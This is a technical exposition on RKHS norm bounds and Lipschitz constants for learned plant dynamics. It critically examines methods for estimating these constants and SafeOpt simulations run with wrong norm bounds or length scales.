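A norm bound can help when the steep parts are short but we don't know where they are. Suppose the residual's slope can reach 10 over a total length of at most 0.04 and is at most 0.2 elsewhere. A slope limit of 10 gives an error bound of 0.5, while the integral formula gives B ≈ 1.46 and an error bound of 0.33 midway between samples. We rarely have this kind of physical knowledge, though.

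### Smoother kernels and more state variables

The next smoother kernel in the same (Matérn) family is (1 + |x − y|)exp(−|x − y|). According to the same source, its squared norm is e(a)² + e′(a)² + ¼∫(e + 2e′ + e″)² dx. For x² on [−1, 1] this gives a norm of 3.23, which again agrees with the table of Wenzel and colleagues. Because the formula contains the second derivative, a slope limit no longer gives a finite B.

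Suppose that mechanics also limits the residual's second derivative to M = 20. Expanding the square and bounding each term gives B ≈ 10.3. Midway between samples P is about 0.0066, so the error bound is 0.07. This is tighter than the 0.32 from the rougher kernel but looser than the 0.025 from the parabola argument, which uses M directly. Each smoother kernel needs a limit on one more derivative and gives a fast-changing function a much larger norm. In the table of Wenzel and colleagues, sin(2πx) has norm 4.5 for the roughest kernel, 21.2 for the next and 64.7 for the third.

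The requirement also grows with the number of state variables. The spaces of Matérn kernels are Sobolev spaces, and a Sobolev space of order τ contains functions whose derivatives up to order τ have finite integrals when squared (fractional orders fill in between the whole ones). *The BdryMatérn GP* (2025) gives the order for a Matérn kernel as ν + d/2, where d is the number of variables and ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter. The roughest of the usual choices, exp(−|x − y|), has ν = ½, so it needs one derivative for one variable, one and a half for two, and three and a half for six. No choice of ν avoids this, because a Sobolev space of order d/2 or less has no kernel. With six variables we therefore need limits on more than three derivatives of the plant, and few engineers could justify a limit on the third derivative of a friction force.

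Even with those limits, the Sobolev description only determines which functions have a finite norm. The Sobolev norm and the kernel's norm are equivalent, meaning each is at most some constant times the other, and calculating a numerical B requires the value of that constant.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm, looking for a practical way to obtain B. Formulas based on finitely many function values work for any kernel, but numerically they produce lower bounds. For many kernels, the norm can be written in terms of the Fourier transform, which shows that it penalises high frequencies. This is of little practical help because engineers measure frequencies in time, for example in vibration tests, while the formula refers to oscillations across the state space. They conclude that, to their knowledge, nobody can currently derive a numerical upper bound from realistic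 assumptions in non-trivial cases. They also reject choosing a very large B to be safe, since users cannot judge what counts as large.

The calculations above are compatible with this conclusion, since they cover one variable and give bounds no better than the direct ones. When we know the plant well enough to compute B, we often don't need B. For example, the gravity term 10.9 sin θ on the interval from −π to π has norm 10.9√π = 19.3 for the roughest kernel. But somebody who knows that the term is a multiple of sin θ can find the multiple from one exact measurement at θ = π/2, and then knows the plant everywhere. A slope limit requires less knowledge, because a limit on stiffness or on the gradient of a force is enough, even if we don't know the shape of the function.

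Knowing how steep a plant's dynamics are can at least show that a proposed norm bound B is too small. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) collects conditions under which every function in an RKHS is Lipschitz. For the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), a function of norm B has slope at most √2·B. A plant with a slope of 10.9 somewhere must therefore have a norm of at least 7.7, so an engineer who knows of such a slope can reject B = 5 without taking measurements.

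### Plants with jumps

Some common plants have no Lipschitz constant. Coulomb friction (dry friction between sliding surfaces) opposes the motion with the same force at any speed. If it exerts a torque of 0.02 N·m on the 0.5 m pendulum, the angular acceleration jumps by 1.07 rad/s² as the speed passes through zero. The average slope of acceleration against speed is 533 between −0.001 and 0.001 rad/s and 5,333 between −0.0001 and 0.0001 rad/s, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so no finite K is large enough.

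The one-step map of a pendulum with Coulomb friction still has a Lipschitz constant. Friction never drives two paths apart, because it slows the faster one at least as much as the slower one. The earlier calculation of the gap between paths still holds, so for a rod of at least 0.9 m the constant over 0.05 s is again 1.35. An engineer with this kind of plant could learn the next state instead of the rate of change, but the resulting bound would be coarse. With a covering radius of 0.05, the envelopes leave an uncertainty of up to 0.07, while friction changes the speed of the 0.5 m pendulum by only 0.027 rad/s in one step.

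This argument fails if friction is stronger at rest than in motion, as it usually is. For example, a pendulum might need a torque of 0.03 N·m to start moving but meet only 0.02 N·m of friction once it moves. If two such pendulums start at rest at almost the same angle, one can stay still while the other starts to move. After 0.05 s their speeds differ by about 0.013 rad/s, however close the two starting angles were.

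Impacts also violate the premise for the one-step map. Suppose a ball reaches the floor at 2 m/s and rebounds at 1.6 m/s. If one ball lands just before the end of the step and another, starting from almost the same state, lands just after it, their velocities at the end of the step differ by 3.6 m/s. A real floor gives way slightly, so in principle the slope of acceleration against position is finite. But if the contact lasts one millisecond, treating the floor as a spring gives a slope of (π/0.001)², or about 10 million per second squared. Even if every state were within a millimetre of a sample, the error bound for the acceleration would be nearly 10,000 m/s².

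The effect of a relay, which switches an input on or off, depends on the direction of the switch. A heater that turns on below a set temperature pulls the state towards the switching point and behaves like friction. Other relays push the state away from the switching point. If ẋ = 1 for positive x and ẋ = −1 for negative x, two states that start 0.002 apart on either side of zero are 0.102 apart after 0.05 s.

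If we know where the jump is, we can split the domain there and apply the slope argument on each side. Each side needs its own samples, because a sample from one side gives no information about the other. This works well for Coulomb friction, which jumps at zero speed, and less well for a worn gear, where the position of the jump drifts.

### Functions outside the kernel's space

A function with a jump has infinite norm for every kernel discussed so far, but a function with a kink can have a finite norm for some of them. For |x| on [−1, 1], the integral formula gives a squared norm of 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3 for the roughest Matérn kernel, so the norm is √(7/3) ≈ 1.5275. Wenzel and colleagues list the same value. They list the norm for the two smoother kernels as infinite, since |x| has no square-integrable second derivative.

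With two state variables, the roughest kernel also excludes functions with kinks. It requires one and a half derivatives, and a function with a kink along a line falls just short of that. If the kink runs parallel to an axis, multiplying two one-variable kernels, exp(−|x₁ − y₁|)·exp(−|x₂ − y₂|), makes the norm finite again. For example, |x₁| on the square [−1, 1]² has norm √(7/3)·√2 ≈ 2.16. A function with a kink along a diagonal still has infinite norm.

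Scampicchio and colleagues describe the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²), as the customary choice, but its reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains no polynomial except zero. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) credits the result for constants to a 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann, and its extension to all polynomials to a 2010 paper by Minh. The right-hand side of a linear plant such as ẋ = −0.5x is a nonzero polynomial, so no finite norm bound B is correct for it.

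We can see why from a power series. The kernel equals e^(−x²)e^(−y²) times the sum of (2xy)ⁿ/n!, so a function of the form e^(−x²)(a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …) has squared norm equal to the sum of aₙ²n!/2ⁿ. For the constant function 1, the bracketed series is e^(x²), and the squared norm is 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …. The mth term shrinks only like 1/√m, so the sum is infinite. By the same calculation, the bump exp(−cx²) has a finite norm only if c is between 0 and 2. A bump with c of 2 or more is therefore too narrow to be in the kernel's space, even though it is also Gaussian. Fiedler and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, where the kernel belongs to the right family but has the wrong length scale.

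The exclusion of constants and linear functions matters less than it appears to. Stopping the series for the constant 1 after seven terms gives a function of norm 1.71 that stays within 0.0001 of 1 everywhere on [0, 1]. We can therefore use B = 1.71 for this constant plant if we add 0.0001 to the noise limit. This does not work for a kink, because close approximations to it have enormous norms in this space.

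Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, object to the kernel on broader grounds. Using it means assuming that the plant is analytic, which they call "rarely, if ever, true". In one of their examples, the domain is [−2, 2]² but the data lie only in [1, 2]². The variance, which is the square of the power function P, is essentially zero throughout [0, 1]², so a bound PB would be close to zero there even though there are no data. They add that estimating the length scale from the data does not fix this.

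With 21 evenly spaced samples on the unit interval and a length scale of 2, the kernel matrix has a condition number (the factor by which solving the equations can magnify rounding errors) above 10²⁴, well beyond what double-precision arithmetic can resolve. Software works around this by adding a small noise term, which changes the model. A suggested default is a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2. Either choice is safer for most plants, but both exclude kinks.

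### Adding the missing functions

The usual fix is to add a kernel whose space contains the missing functions. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) shows that for any function h, the product h(x)h(y) is a kernel whose space contains h. Adding 1 to the Gaussian kernel therefore adds the constant functions to its space, and adding xy adds the linear functions. In the sum of two spaces, the squared norm of a function is the smallest total of squared norms over all ways of splitting it into one part from each space. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) describes the combination of linear and Gaussian kernels as particularly suitable for functions with a linear part and a smooth nonlinear part.

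Knowledge of the plant's mechanics can give a bound on the norm of the linear part of its dynamics. Under the kernel xy, the function αx has norm |α|, so a bound on |α| is also a bound on the norm. The same holds with several state variables, where the norm is the length of the coefficient vector. The nonlinear part still needs its own norm bound B.

The repair can widen the error bound, since the enlarged space contains more functions that are zero at the samples. Midway between two samples, the bound hardly widens. The average of the two neighbours predicts every linear function exactly there, and with the exponential kernel P stays at 0.22 even if we put no limit on the linear part. At the ends of the running example, where the samples are all on one side, P rises only from 0.31 to about 0.32.

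Subtracting a known model first also removes most of the linear part of the dynamics, but seldom all of it. For a pendulum, Koller and colleagues use a known model that is linearised around the upright position, with too low a mass and no friction. The residual therefore has one linear term from the friction and another from the error in the mass. They learn the residual with a linear kernel combined with a Matérn kernel, which covers both terms.

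The same construction can also represent a jump at a known place. If h(ω) is the sign of the velocity, adding the kernel h(ω)h(ω′) puts Coulomb friction in the space, and its norm equals the acceleration the friction causes. For the pendulum with 0.02 N·m of friction, the norm is 0.53, which an engineer can get from a friction test. If the position of the jump is known only to within a strip of states, as with a worn stop, no added kernel represents it exactly. The engineer can exclude that strip from the kernel argument and use a limit on the force itself as the error bound there.

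## Numerical tests of methods that estimate the constants

Engineers who cannot derive a slope limit or a norm bound from the physics of the plant usually estimate it from samples. Finitely many samples can show that a proposed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough, so each estimation method must also assume something about how the plant behaves between samples. Most tests apply the methods to functions whose constants are known exactly. These functions are nearly always smooth at the scale of the sample spacing, so the tests measure accuracy when the assumption holds.

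### The steepest observed slope, with a margin

The simplest method, which goes back to Strongin in 1973, multiplies the steepest slope between any two samples by a factor greater than 1. It assumes that the plant is nowhere steeper than this product.

For the function sin(2πx), whose true constant is 6.28, the ten samples of the running example give a steepest slope of 6.18, so multiplying it by a factor of 1.02 is enough. With three samples at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the steepest slope is 1.47 and the factor must be 4.3. The right factor depends on how narrow the plant's features are compared with the sample spacing, and the engineer doesn't know how narrow they are.

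Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, reject such estimates as "provably unreliable". They need a constant for the unmodelled part of a plant to compute a stabilising controller. If the constant is too large, the computation can fail, but any controller it returns is also valid for the true constant. If the constant is too small, the controller is no longer guaranteed to stabilise the plant.

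### Fitting the distribution of the steepest slopes

In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed a way to choose the margin from the data, and Knuth and colleagues use a version of it for the residual. The method draws many random pairs of states, divides them into batches and records the steepest slope in each batch. These maxima never exceed the true constant, but their distribution can be used to estimate it.

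For h(x) = x² on [0, 1], the slope between two distinct points x and y is x + y, which can approach 2 but never reach it. The chance that a random pair has a slope within t of 2 is t²/2, so the chance that all 100 pairs in a batch fall short of 2 by more than t is about exp(−50t²). The batch maxima average about 1.87. They follow a reverse Weibull distribution whose upper end is 2, so fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to many batch maxima recovers 2.

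In extreme-value theory, if the rescaled maxima of growing batches converge to a distribution, it belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Knuth and colleagues fit this distribution by maximum likelihood, check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, and add 1.96 standard errors to the fitted upper end. They present the result as an overestimate of the constant with probability 97.5%. Their planner needs three such constants, so the probability that all three are overestimates is 0.975³, or about 93%.

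The experiment on a simulated plant with two states and two inputs used 1,000 extra samples. The fitted upper end was 0.117, with a margin of 0.0007 and a p-value of 0.56. For the quadrotor, a million samples gave an upper end of 0.205, with a margin of 0.011 and a p-value of 0.43. Neither experiment compares the estimate with the residual's true constant. Passing the test is also weak support for the fit, because the test uses the same maxima that determined the fit and is therefore easier to pass than the 5% level suggests.

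Knuth and colleagues note that the 97.5% is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The quadrotor's batches are far from that limit because its samples lie in twelve dimensions. If the samples spread evenly over the box that contains the training data, two random samples are typically about 2.5 apart, and fewer than one pair in 50,000 is closer than 0.5. Nearly all the observed slopes are therefore averages over long distances, which tend to smooth out steep parts of the residual. A pair shows the steepest slope only if both samples land close together where the residual is steepest.

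The method also requires a deterministic plant and exact measurements. If each reading can be off by 0.01, noise alone can produce a slope of 200 between two states 0.0001 apart.

### Smoothing the distribution of all slopes

Chakrabarty and colleagues use the slopes between all pairs of samples instead of batch maxima. They estimate the distribution of these slopes by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump at each observed slope and adds the humps up. The humps are called kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernels that generate an RKHS. The estimated constant is the largest slope at which the density exceeds a threshold β. Since each hump extends beyond its slope, the estimate usually lies a little above the steepest observed slope.

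They assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and reaches its steepest slope within the region spanned by the samples. They then prove that, with n random samples of a function of q variables, some pair of samples has a slope of at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ, except with probability at most 3exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)). L is the true Lipschitz constant, and κ depends only on q. Halving δ at the same failure probability requires twice as many samples with one variable and 2,048 times as many with six.

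The theorem shows that the steepest observed slope comes close to the true constant L, but not that the smoothed estimate exceeds it, so it gives no upper bound on L. C₀ also depends on the function's second derivative near its steepest point, and the guarantee holds only once δ is small enough for that function. If the function has a narrow bump, δ has to be small compared with the bump's width.

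Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the method on five functions of one variable, with 100 runs for each setting. For x − x³/3 on [−1, 1], whose constant is 1, the average estimate was 1.018 with 100 samples and 1.005 with 500 (β = 0.01). For a function designed to make Strongin's method fail, whose constant is 8.378, the average was 8.969 with 100 samples and 8.507 with 500. Lowering β to 0.0001 raised the estimates. Across all settings, the average estimate was 0.5% to 15% too high, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that every run overestimated the constant.

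Some of these margins are small. For x − x³/3 with 500 samples and β = 0.0001, the estimates averaged 1.010 with a standard deviation of 0.009. If they were normally distributed, about one run in eight would have been too low, so their distribution must be skewed upwards. With one variable and 500 samples, the steepest observed slope is very close to the true constant, so a small margin is enough.

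The threshold can also exclude the steepest observed slope. Suppose that one of the 4,950 pairs among 100 samples has a slope of 10, because one sample landed on a bump, and all the other slopes are below 2. If the humps are Gaussian with a width of 0.05, the density at 10 is 0.0016, which is below β = 0.01. The estimate therefore stays near 2, even though the constant must be at least 10. With β = 0.0001, the estimate is 10.1. A user can avoid this error by rejecting any estimate below the steepest observed slope.

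### Norms that grow with the number of samples

Estimates of the RKHS norm usually start from the norm of the interpolant s, which approaches the plant's norm from below as the samples become denser. For the function x² on [−1, 1] and the kernel exp(−|x − y|), the true norm is 1.59, and interpolants through 10, 20 and 40 samples at the midpoints of equal subintervals have norms of 1.32, 1.45 and 1.52.

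According to Wenzel and colleagues, Hashimoto and others were the first, in 2022, to propose using this growth to estimate the norm, but they gave no systematic procedure. Tokmak, Fiedler and others then suggested a formula that assumes the norm grows along an exponential curve. The formula needs noise-free, evenly spaced samples and has no guarantee.

### Random functions that fit the same data

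*PACSBO* generates thousands of random functions that pass through the measurements, up to noise, and averages their norms. It assumes that the plant's norm is at most the average over infinitely many such functions. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. In a test with a true norm of 1 and 5,000 random functions, the smallest accepted bound was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The paper acknowledges that some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm that have been sampled at only a few points.

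*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a high quantile. The paper estimates the norm of a reward function that scores controller settings, but the method could apply to any function in an RKHS. Each random function is a weighted sum of at least 500 kernel functions. Some are centred on the sampled points, with weights chosen so that the sum fits the measurements. The others have random centres, and their weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

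The method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards up to about 78 of the largest and returns the largest that remains. If more than 10% of all such functions had a norm above the returned value, the probability of finding so few among 1,000 would be below 1%. If the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution, then with 99% confidence the returned value is at least as large as the true norm with probability 90%.

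A recurrent neural network provides a second estimate from two sequences, the norm of the Gaussian-process mean and a measure of sampling density, both recorded after each new measurement. Tokmak and colleagues trained it on 280,000 examples from 1,000 artificial functions with norms between 0.5 and 30. Its typical error on held-out examples was 0.005. The method returns the larger of the network's estimate and the quantile, so the network can only make the result more cautious, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

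To test the method, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and estimated each norm from a growing number of random samples. The method underestimated two of the norms, fewer than the twenty that a 10% failure rate would allow. However, the test functions resemble the functions that the method generates, because both are random sums of kernel functions.

The settings also favoured a good result. If the measurements are exact, the squared norm of a random function that fits them averages

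‖s‖² + (m/3) × (the average of P² over the domain),

where m is the number of randomly weighted terms, P is the power function and 1/3 is the mean square of a weight drawn between −1 and 1. (The part of each random term that the samples do not determine is orthogonal to s and has norm P at the term's centre.) Without any samples, 500 terms give a typical norm of √(500/3) = 12.9, above every norm in the test. Most of the initial margin therefore comes from two settings that the user chooses, the number of terms and the limit on the weights. Tokmak and colleagues point out that their settings allow norms of up to 500. Reaching 500 would require all the weights to be at their limit with the same sign and all the centres to coincide, so random draws come nowhere near it.

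They acknowledge that the premise imposes a prior on the function and puts the method essentially in a Bayesian setting. The 90% therefore applies to a population of functions, as it does when the plant is assumed to be a random draw from a Gaussian process. Both papers also report tuning the controller of a real pendulum without a failure. Nobody knows the norm of that pendulum's reward function, so these runs can't show whether the estimates exceeded it.

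### Extrapolation at a proven rate

Wenzel and colleagues also extrapolate the growing norm of the interpolant s, but they derive the shape of the curve from their theorem on how fast the norm of f − s shrinks. For kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, such as the Matérn kernels, the theorem bounds this norm by C·hᵇ, where h is the covering radius and b depends on how much smoother f is than the RKHS requires.

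Algorithm 1 uses Pythagoras' theorem, ‖s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖f − s‖². As the samples become denser, ‖s‖² should therefore rise towards ‖f‖² roughly as c − c′hᵝ, with β = 2b. The algorithm computes ‖s‖² for increasingly dense sample sets, fits c, c′ and β by least squares, and returns √c as its estimate of ‖f‖.

The squared norms of the three interpolants of x² are 1.737, 2.110 and 2.315, with h = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The increases are 0.373 and 0.205, so the second is 0.55 times the first. If this ratio persists, the remaining increases add up to 0.25, which gives an estimated squared norm of 2.57 and an estimated norm of 1.60. The true norm is 1.59. The largest sample set has only 40 points, and the norm of its interpolant is more than 4% below the true value.

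In this example, the interpolant decays towards zero beyond the last sample on the right, while x² keeps rising. The squared norm missing there is about ½h(f + f′)², with f and f′ taken at the end of the interval. The two ends together contribute about 9h, much more than the loss between samples, so the squared norm approaches its limit roughly in proportion to h. Consistent with this, the fitted β was close to 1 in most of the tests by Wenzel and colleagues. With the same kernel, it was 2.13 for (x² − 1)², where f and f′ are zero at both ends.

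Algorithm 2 is meant to give an upper bound. It uses a sequence of sample sets, each containing the previous one, whose covering radius h shrinks by a constant factor from one set to the next. It computes the norm of the difference between successive interpolants, fits a power of h to these norms, and extends the fitted curve to infinitely many further sets. The squares of the fitted norms form a geometric series. The algorithm adds the sum of this series to the squared norm of the first interpolant and returns the square root.

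In the derivation, each difference has norm at most 2C·hᵝ (now with β = b), which would give a true upper bound if C were known. Algorithm 2 instead fits a least-squares curve to the observed differences, and this curve runs through the middle of the data rather than above it. The algorithm's result is therefore an upper bound only if the later differences stay at or below the fitted curve on balance. With only three sample sets, Algorithms 1 and 2 perform the same extrapolation and return the same number.

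Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable and three of two variables, using up to 513 samples in one dimension and 81² = 6,561 in two. The table gives some of their results for functions on [−1, 1]. Matérn 0 is the kernel exp(−\|x − y\|), and Matérn 1 and 2 are the next two in order of increasing smoothness.

| Function | Kernel | True norm | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
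|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Matérn 0 | 1.59164 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.68946 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 |

In the sixteen cases with a finite known norm, Algorithm 1 estimated the norm to within about 0.1% and Algorithm 2 to within about 0.5%. Algorithm 1's estimate was too low in three cases. Wenzel and colleagues write that Algorithm 2 always gave an upper bound, but their own estimate of 4.49873 for sin(2πx) with the Matérn 0 kernel is very slightly too low, which confirms that the fit does not preserve the inequality. For the functions of two variables, the true norms are unknown, and the two algorithms' estimates differ by up to 3%.

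These tests require little extrapolation. For x² with Matérn 0, the norm of the interpolant through 513 evenly spaced samples is within 0.4% of the true norm. An engineer with only 40 samples relies much more on the fitted curve.

Wenzel and colleagues also applied Algorithm 1 to a controller for a chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow, so they aimed to replace it with an interpolant whose error never exceeds 0.0051. They estimated that the function mapping the state to the controller's output has a norm of 45.96. To check this value, they fitted a new interpolant to 50 random states and found that its error stayed within the bound 45.96·P at every point of a 100 × 100 grid.

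The check is easy to pass. At every state, the ratio of the error to P is at most the true norm, so a violation would prove that 45.96 is too small. Passing shows only that 45.96 is at least as large as the biggest ratio on the grid, which may also be true of a much smaller constant. The check is easier still because it uses the looser form of the bound, which leaves out the interpolant's own norm.

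The estimate is also too large to be very useful with this bound. To guarantee an error below 0.0051, P would have to stay below 0.00011. With their kernel, which has a length scale of 0.2, that would require samples five billionths apart, even for a function of one variable. Wenzel and colleagues observe that the controller's output is much smoother in some regions than in others, and recommend estimating a separate norm for each region.

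The reactor example also differs from learning a plant because its function is the output of a program, which one can run at any state without noise. Wenzel and colleagues assume such access throughout and leave noisy data to future work. The method needs dense samples, which restricts it to a few variables. Keeping 81 values per axis with six variables would take 282 billion samples. The theory also does not cover the Gaussian kernel.

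They call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples, and they compare this to using the normal distribution for averages of finite samples. The comparison is fair, but the error of the normal approximation can be bounded given a bound on the third moment of the data. The corresponding number here is C, which cannot be determined from the data.

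### What the estimators return when the samples miss a bump

Suppose the plant is x² on [0, 1] plus a triangular bump at x = 0.5 that is 0.001 wide and 0.05 high, so its sides have a slope of 100. A thousand random samples all miss the bump 37% of the time, and the measurements are then exactly those of x². The steepest observed slope is just under 2, and doubling it gives an estimate of about 4. The reverse Weibull fit gives about 2 and can pass its goodness-of-fit test. The smoothed density gives slightly more than 2. All three estimates are too small by a factor of at least 25. In the quadrotor's twelve dimensions, a million random samples all miss even a bump that spans a quarter of each axis 94% of the time.

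Sampling the bump does not always reveal it, because the Weibull method compares random pairs. A sample at the top of the bump usually has a partner far away, and the slope between them exceeds 2 only if the partner is within about 0.05 on one side or 0.02 on the other. More than nine times out of ten, the bump does not affect the batch maximum. Comparing each sample with its nearest neighbours would reveal the bump.

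The norm estimates of Wenzel and colleagues have the same problem with much denser data. With 513 evenly spaced samples of x² on [−1, 1], adding a triangular bump of height 0.1 that fits between two neighbouring samples changes none of the interpolants. Algorithms 1 and 2 therefore both still return 1.592, while the plant's norm rises to 2.77. At the top of the bump, the error bound from the estimate is 0.07, but the actual error is 0.10. The theorem still covers this plant with a larger C, but the predicted rate becomes visible only when samples land on the bump.

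Random functions are the only exception, because they vary between the samples even when the measurements do not. In the running example, where the residual is zero at every sample, the extrapolation methods return zero or fail because there is no growth to fit. With the exponential kernel, 500 terms and weights between −1 and 1, the formula above gives a typical norm of 2.4 for the random functions, and the method of Tokmak and colleagues returns roughly 2.8.

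This estimate covers the earlier bump of height 0.5, which has a norm of 2.24, but it is too small for a bump of height 1, which has a norm of 4.5. If the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1, the estimate would be 0.28, too small for either bump. To choose a large enough limit on the weights, the engineer would already have to know how tall a bump the plant can have.

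## Simulations with the assumption made wrong on purpose

All the estimates in the previous section can be too low without this showing in the data. To see the effect of a wrong constant, we need a function whose true constant we know, so that we can give the method a false one and count the failures. Fiedler and colleagues did this for the RKHS norm in a 2024 paper, using simulations of safe Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning machines that relies on the same error bounds as a learned dynamics model.

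### Tuning without unsafe trials

Safe Bayesian optimisation looks for good settings of a machine, such as the gains of a controller, by trying them on the machine itself. The unknown function f now maps a setting to a score, and a setting is safe if its score is at least some threshold h. The algorithm starts from a setting known to be safe and has to find a high score without ever trying an unsafe setting.

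SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, fits a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far. At each setting x it computes a lower limit μ(x) − βσ(x), where β comes from a high-probability bound and depends on the norm bound B. A setting x′ counts as safe if the lower limit at some safe setting x, minus L|x − x′|, is at least h, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the score. With h = 0, a lower limit of 0.3 and L = 2, every setting within 0.15 of x counts as safe.

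Among the safe settings that might have the highest score or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest uncertainty. Settings that can enlarge the safe set tend to lie near its edge, so a lower limit that is too high can soon lead to an unsafe trial. The user cannot safely adjust β by trial and error, because a trial with a bad value may break the machine.

### A scaling factor that ignores the norm

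Many implementations skip the formula for β and set it to a constant, often 2. To test this shortcut, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10 for a squared exponential kernel. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed within μ ± 2σ. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

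That standard deviation is close to 4,450, the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 10,000 with this mean. The band must therefore have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for most of the others. The likely reason is that the measurements all came from the interval between 0 and 1, a quarter of the range that the check covered. Far from the data, the mean is near 0 and σ is near 1, so the band runs from −2 to 2 whatever the noise. If a function exceeds 2 there, the band fails in every repetition. A norm of 10 allows values up to 10, and a valid β would have been above 10.

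The 27% average therefore depends on how many of the random functions happen to be large in unsampled regions, and the rate in densely sampled regions could be quite different. But a uniform bound is supposed to hold in unsampled regions too.

### A norm bound four times too small

A band that fails somewhere causes an unsafe trial only if the algorithm tries a setting where the failure matters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of norm 10. With β = 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. With the proper formula and the true norm, none did. With the proper formula but B = 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs did, although the formula was set to allow at most 1%, or 100 runs.

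Those counts match the worst results in a larger comparison of 100 functions with 10,000 runs each, so they describe an unfavourable function. The table also gives the averages. The final score is that of the setting the algorithm considers best after 20 trials, on a scale from the threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%). LoSBO, in the last row, is the proposed remedy.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs not started | Final score |
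|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The guarantee applies to each function separately, so a low average failure rate over many random functions does not show that the algorithm kept it. With B = 2.5, the average is below 1%, but the worst function's failure rate is thirteen times the permitted one. An engineer whose one machine resembles that function would face the higher rate.

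Setting B four times too small often does no harm because the error bound allows for the tallest bump of norm B that fits between the samples. Random functions spread their norm over the whole interval, so their error seldom comes near that height. The simulations therefore probably understate the harm a too-small B could do on a plant with a feature hidden between samples. This is also why using the true norm produced no unsafe trials in a million runs, although the guarantee allowed 10,000.

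The wrong constant also looks better on every measure except safety. With B = 2.5, the final score is six points higher than with the true norm, and far fewer runs fail to start. If no safety violation happened to occur during tuning, an engineer would see only these improvements.

### A norm bound that is too large

Overestimating the norm never caused an unsafe trial. With B = 20, however, more than two thirds of the runs did not start, presumably because SafeOpt could not certify any setting beyond the starting point. Fiedler and colleagues call this "getting stuck".

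The lower limit at the starting point shows how this happens. In the main experiments, the noise was at most 0.01 and λ, the noise variance used in the fit, was also 0.01. After one measurement, σ is about 0.1 at the measured setting, so βσ is about 1.0 for B = 10 and 2.0 for B = 20. SafeOpt's bounds on the score there are then 1 or 2 away from its estimate, although the measurement was accurate to 0.01. After all 20 trials at the same setting, βσ is still 0.23 for B = 10 and 0.46 for B = 20. SafeOpt therefore can't certify any new setting from a starting point whose score is 0.2 above the threshold, even with the exact norm.

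So a user can't choose a huge B to be safe. When B was set to twice the true norm, the share of runs that did not start rose from 30% to 68%.

### The wrong length scale

The formula for β also assumes the right kernel, and users usually fit the kernel's length scale (called the bandwidth earlier) to data. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt using Matérn kernels with the correct norm but a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since an average over functions can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

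Lengthening the length scale makes the constant B wrong even when the plant stays in the space. For a Matérn kernel, changing the length scale changes the norms of the functions in the space but not which functions belong to it. For example, the function k(x, 0) has norm 1 under the kernel k(x, y) = (1 + |x − y|)exp(−|x − y|). Stretching the length scale by a factor of four raises this function's norm to 3.0, and the norm of a function that changes very quickly can grow by a factor of up to 8. If B equalled the function's norm under the old kernel, it is then too small for the new one.

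Meanwhile, the error bound shrinks. In the running example with the kernel exp(−|x − y|), the largest error midway between samples is 0.22 for B = 1. With a length scale of 4 instead of 1, the formula gives 0.11. The longer length scale also doubles the norm of a quickly changing function, so the correct bound would still be about 0.22. The formula gives a smaller bound only because B was left at 1.

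Making the length scale too short is a milder error. If it is five times too short, the norm of any function of one variable grows by a factor of at most √5, or about 2.2, for this family. The error bound becomes wide, however, because each measurement gives little information about nearby points. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale this short, the final scores fell by more than with the long one, and they report no unsafe trials for this case.

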